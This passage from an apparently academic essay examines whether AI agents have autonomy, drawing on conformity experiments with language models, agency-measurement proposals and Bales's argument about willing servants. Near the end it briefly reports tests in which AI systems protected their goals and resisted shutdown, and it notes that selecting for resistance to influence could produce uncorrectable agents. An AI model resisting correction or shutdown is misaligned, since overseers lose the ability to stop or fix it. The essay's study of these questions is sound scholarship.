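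Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that the fine changed how parents saw the extra time. They had felt bad about taking advantage of a teacher's generosity, but now they were buying a service. When the price went back to zero, they didn't start feeling guilty again. If this is right, the fine replaced a moral reason to be on time with a weaker financial one.

The other explanation is that the fine gave parents information. They may have worried that a centre would do something drastic if they were late too often, perhaps even expel their child. By announcing such a small fine, the owners revealed that nothing worse was likely, and the parents still knew this after the fine was removed. On this account, the parents had been acting from fear rather than goodwill and then lost that fear, so we can learn nothing from the fine about how pressure affects a person's own reasons.

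The experiment can't distinguish between these two, which have opposite implications for autonomy. It also doesn't show that fines in general fail. The ten-shekel fine was less than the cost of an hour of babysitting, and a fine of several hundred would surely have brought parents back on time, as Gneezy and Rustichini would accept. Only six centres had the fine, and the follow-up lasted four weeks, so the result is best taken as one example of what a small fine can do.

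### People facing extortion

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested a case missing from these experiments, in which one player uses pressure to take an unfair share. They had 60 students each play 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program. Some programs were extortionate in Press and Dyson's sense, meaning they fixed their own gains at a multiple of the student's. Others were generous, and let the student come out ahead whenever the two fell short of full cooperation.

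The extortionate programs earned more than their opponents, as the theory predicts, but less than the generous programs did. Over time, students cooperated more with the generous programs. They did not cooperate fully with the extortionate ones, although they would have earned more by doing so.

A player can hurt an extortioner by holding back, while losing fairly little. Against the strategy with a factor of 3 described earlier, a player who cooperates only half the time, instead of always, loses 0.39 points a round, while the extortioner loses 1.17. The extortioner then earns less than the 3 points it would get from ordinary mutual cooperation. With this strategy, the extortioner earns more than it would from mutual cooperation only if the other player averages more than 1.67 points a round.

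The result changed when Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, told people they were playing against a computer and let them play for much longer. Extortion then earned more than generosity. People eventually cooperated with both kinds of program at similar rates, and more than half of the extortionate programs finished with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

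The difference may arise partly because, as Press and Dyson pointed out, holding out is pointless against an extortioner that will never change. People in the longer experiment also had more time to learn which choices earned them the most. They may have disliked the terms as much as Hilbe and colleagues' students did, and cooperated because they saw no way to improve them.

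## Whether artificial agents have autonomy to lose

In de Curtò and de Zarzà's first simulation, each agent is only a few numbers, and it would be strange to say that it governs itself by its own judgement and values. Self-government is harder to rule out for the agents in de Curtò and colleagues' second simulation, because they use a language model to react to messages. Both papers present their formulas as measures of autonomy.

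"Autonomy retention" in artificial agents can be understood in at least three ways. The term may just be a name for how little an agent's output changes. The agents may have a modest autonomy that requires only stable goals and some sensitivity to reasons. Or their independence may matter for people's sake, whether or not the agents have anything to lose.

### Output without a standpoint

A person who gives in to pressure usually had a view of her own beforehand, but it is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a language-model agent. In the second simulation, every personality ran on the same kind of model, and the differences between them came from their prompts and a few settings. If the agents have no views of their own, a low autonomy score means only that a message changed a model's output, not that an agent lost autonomy.

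Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that future AI systems could lose autonomy, but he assumes that current ones have no moral status and "arguably lack desires too". Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, holds that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer. But she is writing about legal personality, and an artefact could have a little autonomy while falling well short of being our peer.

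Experiments on conformity give some support to the sceptical reading. Researchers usually test whether a model gives up a correct answer when several other agents all give the same wrong one, much as the psychologist Solomon Asch did with people in the 1950s. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested how much of this effect depends on the other agents. They gave six small language models questions from seven datasets, inserted six lines that asserted an answer, and asked the questions again. Some lines named a speaker, and others just repeated "The answer is B."

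| Who asserts the answer | Right answers abandoned after six wrong lines | Wrong answers corrected after six right lines |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Numbered people | 57.4% | 55.5% |
| Named peers who sound fairly sure | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% | 78.4% |

The models abandoned 10.3 per cent of their right answers when the researchers only asked them to double-check. Most of the apparent conformity therefore didn't depend on attributing the text to a speaker. The two columns are nearly equal in every row, so false text swayed these models about as easily as true text. In this they resemble the credulous agent in the test described earlier. Even when all six unattributed lines asserted the right answer, the models abandoned it in 25.7 per cent of the cases where they had already given it.

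The comparison between the columns is rough, because one covers questions that a model first got right and the other covers questions it first got wrong. The models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning step by step. The experiment doesn't show that the models have no standpoint, since people also find repeated claims more believable and we don't conclude from this that people have no views.

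Larger models don't simply repeat what they read either. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every frontier model conformed, but how much they did so depended heavily on how close the suggested answer was to the model's own, and answers far from it had a negligible effect. Something in the model evidently limits what other agents can get it to say, whether or not we call it a standpoint.

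### Stable goals and sensitivity to reasons

On a more generous reading, an agent has some autonomy if it has stable goals and adjusts its actions in response to relevant reasons, even if it isn't conscious. Fischer and Ravizza's account of people also emphasises responsiveness to reasons.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose a way to measure something close to the first half of this. They divide an AI system's agency into three dimensions, which they want to keep separate from its intelligence:

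- preference rigidity, or how consistently it keeps the same preferences across tasks;
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds without asking people for guidance;
- goal persistence, or how far it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles.

Boddy and Joseph would measure each dimension with a probe, a simple function that estimates a property from the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. A second probe would supply a direction, *v*, in which to change those numbers. The system would replace *h*, the numbers at some stage of the computation, with *h* + *αv*, and adjust *α* until the first probe gave the desired reading between −1 and 1. They call these controls "agency sliders" and report no experiments with them.

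None of the three dimensions requires an agent to respond to reasons. A program that pursued a pointless goal forever, never asked for guidance and never changed its preferences could score highly on all of them. Independent operation is autonomy only in the engineers' sense. And if someone can set how firmly an agent holds its goals with a slider, that firmness is poor evidence that the agent governs itself. Boddy and Joseph don't claim otherwise. They regard agency as a risk at any level and want regulators to be able to limit it.

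There is some evidence that language models respond to reasons. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and a game in which players contribute to a common fund, with and without a moral context. In one context, the agent runs a company that can win customers by violating users' privacy. All nine models cooperated more on average in the moral contexts, although this lowered their payoffs. GPT-4o's cooperation rose from 20.1 to 68.1 per cent. But cooperation in these contexts ranged from 7.9 per cent for Qwen-3-235B-A22B to 76.3 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. The models may also have responded to words associated with good behaviour rather than to the reasons. A story with similar vocabulary but nothing moral at stake would help to distinguish these explanations.

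Backmann and colleagues also measured how often each agent's move matched its opponent's previous move. Half the opponents always cooperated and half always defected, so an agent that ignored them would score about 50 per cent. In the moral contexts, GPT-4o-mini scored 52.7 per cent and Claude-3.7-Sonnet 76.1. An agent that cooperates less with someone who exploits it may be responding to a good reason, although GPT-4o-mini would seem to do better if judged by preference rigidity.

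Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 models on nine tasks in which seven other agents all gave the same wrong answer. The models gave up their own answer for the group's in 13.3 per cent of trials. When the researchers told them to reason first, this fell to 6.7 per cent, as we would expect if reasons had some influence on them.

However, a meaningless label reduced conformity even more than reasoning did. When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to Group Blue and the others to Group Green, conformity fell to 4.2 per cent without any instruction to reason. If autonomy retention just means how little others change an agent's answers, the label preserved more autonomy than reasoning did. But the label gave the model no better grounds for resisting, and the model would presumably have discounted correct answers from Group Green too.

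Groups of language models can cooperate at rates similar to those of human groups, which might also suggest that the models decide much as people do. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with people who had played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. For the detailed comparison, they chose the model closest to the human cooperation rate, a version of Llama 4. On a grid of 625 players, cooperation fell early and then levelled off for both the model and people, averaging 29.1 per cent for the model and 36.8 per cent for people.

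Individual agents and people were much less alike. Individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points among people and 6.9 among agents. After defecting, the agents on the grid also responded to their neighbours' cooperation in the opposite direction from people. On a second network, where some players had many more neighbours than others, simulated players who chose at random, cooperating at the average human rate, reproduced the spread among people better than the language model did. A human-like cooperation rate is therefore no evidence that agents decide for themselves, although they could do so without deciding as people do.

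### Willing servants

Bales gives a reason to doubt that stable goals and good reasoning are enough for autonomy. He imagines future AI systems that are roughly as sophisticated as humans and have moral status, meaning that they matter for their own sake. Their makers designed them to want only to serve people. They enjoy serving, could leave at any time, and never had other desires for anyone to overwrite. Bales thinks that making such servants would still impair their autonomy. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends designing robots that want to serve human ends.

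Bales first argues that all of such a servant's aims derive from other people's. It vacuums because someone else wants a clean room, and cooks because someone else wants to eat. Bales compares it to Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. She plausibly lacks self-respect, and Bales thinks that a being with no independent desires at all would lack it even more.

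Bales also appeals to the origin of a willing servant's desires. In an example from Alfred Mele, a dean hypnotises Beth, a relaxed student, to make her psychologically like her industrious classmate Ann. The two are now much alike, but only Ann seems autonomous. On Mele's view, a desire that someone implants in a person compels her if she is practically unable to shed it. A willing servant can't shed its desire to serve, because it has no other desires that could lead it to change. Bales prefers a different explanation, that the servant's makers disrespect its agency by directing it entirely towards their own wishes.

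One objection is that breeding labradors to enjoy retrieving seems harmless. Bales replies that labradors want many other things too. Another objection is that the servant is no worse off, since it wouldn't otherwise have existed. But an act can be wrong without leaving anyone worse off, as when a husband changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier while she is out of the room.

Bales assumes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history and relations with others. Frankfurt could reply that the servant wholeheartedly endorses its desires and therefore governs itself. The comparison with Beth is also imperfect, because the dean overrode her existing desires, while the servant had none to override. Bales's argument from derivative desires doesn't depend on that comparison and seems stronger. He admits that he may be applying human standards to beings that don't share our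 needs, though he doubts it.

If Bales is right, a measure of autonomy retention would miss the willing servant's loss of autonomy. It measures how far an influence changes an agent, but the servant's makers shaped its desires when they created it, so there was no earlier agent to change. A willing servant that ignored every message from a coordinator could therefore get a perfect score.

### Independence for other people's sake

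Suppose a shopper sends an agent to buy a printer, and the seller's program convinces the agent that only one is left when there are hundreds. The shopper pays too much whether or not the agent had any autonomy to lose, so knowing how easily others can mislead such an agent is useful in either case.

Groups have another reason to want independent agents. If five agents are each right 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right about 94 per cent of the time. If four of them copy the first, that falls to 80 per cent. Soffer and colleagues worry that agents who abandon correct judgements under pressure will spread errors through a whole system. They also cite an investigation of a 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the AI agents involved called themselves "the swarm" and showed strong pressure to conform.

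A single dissenter makes people much less likely to conform. According to Soffer and colleagues, Asch found that one correct ally reduced conformity from about 32 to 5.5 per cent. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) reports a similar effect in language models. One agent faced six others, and its conformity jumped when the number who agreed on a wrong answer rose from five to six, which removed the last dissenter.

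Soffer and colleagues found no such benefit from an ally when the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group. Conformity was 16.7 per cent without an ally, 16.4 per cent with an ally from the same group and 21.4 per cent with an ally from the other group. The studies used different set-ups, so it is unclear which result is typical. The number of other participants may matter less than their unanimity, since ten were often no more influential than five in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*.

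Influence can also spread through a population when nobody is trying to persuade anyone. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents at random from a population, usually of 24. Both agents in a pair picked a name from a list, and each gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could remember its last five rounds, and its prompt didn't mention a population. With each of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one name.

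Which name won sometimes depended on a preference that didn't show up in the agents' first choices, not only on chance. With only two names, Q and M, agents running Llama 3.1 first chose each about half the time, but later favoured M. After failing to match its partner first with M and then with Q, an agent switched back to M 85 per cent of the time. After failing with Q and then with M, it switched back to Q only 45 per cent of the time.

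Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other name. The share needed to overturn a settled convention ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the name. Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models might recognise the game from their training data and reproduce its known outcome. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out that every model they asked answered that it was playing against one partner, and that agents following a memorised script wouldn't have let a minority overturn the convention. This is a good answer to the objection, but it doesn't show that the models lost any autonomy by conforming, because the aim of the game was to match one's partner.

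Shielding agents from each other doesn't guarantee independent judgements either. Five copies of one model may all make the same mistake without communicating, and their vote is then no better than a single answer. Each could still have an autonomy retention of 1. Copying also creates a problem for the rule that the agents voted for. Bryson warns that giving responsibility to anything people can quickly replicate would simply extend the power of capital. Similarly, someone who could add copies of an agent to the electorate could decide the vote.

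### When an agent should give way

An agent that never changes its answers cannot correct its mistakes. In Hu and Qu's experiment, models corrected 78.4 per cent of their wrong answers when the expert panel was right. Suppose a model starts with 70 per cent of its answers right and responds at the rates they found. Its accuracy would rise to about 83 per cent if the panel were always right and fall to about 15 per cent if the panel were always wrong. These figures allow for the 15.7 per cent of right answers that models abandoned even when the panel confirmed them, and the 3.5 per cent of wrong answers that they corrected when the panel was wrong. The panel would have to be right more than about 81 per cent of the time to improve the model's accuracy.

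De Curtò and colleagues' formula doesn't capture this difference. It penalises honest persuasion, so agents that accept an operator's correction score lower than agents that ignore it. A developer who selected agents for high scores could end up with agents that nobody can correct. Boddy and Joseph cite tests in which AI systems protected their goals from change and resisted attempts to shut them down, and they want to be able to reduce preference rigidity and goal persistence.

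An agent can accept correction without losing autonomy. On Raz's account of authority, an agent can have good reason to follow someone who is more likely to be right, and an agent that knows its training may have given it faulty goals has such a reason. But correction matters most when an agent's goals are so faulty that it doesn't recognize this reason. The people responsible for the agent then have to be able to stop it without persuading it. Doing so would override any modest autonomy it has, but the danger to others could justify that, as it can with people.

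For this purpose, a developer needs an agent that resists a stranger's false alarm but stops when its operator tells it to. A single score for resistance to influence can't capture this, because the developer wants high resistance in the first case and low resistance in the second. The developer would need to score the two separately and decide who is entitled to correct the agent, and about what.

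Another solution is to make agents that want to accept correction. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, describes a natural response to the tension between keeping AI safe and treating it well, which is to design systems that genuinely want to serve. But this raises the problem of Bales's willing servants again. He allows that an AI system could serve people to some extent without losing its autonomy, if it also had a range of other desires that it could revise. Those desires might also give it reasons to resist correction.
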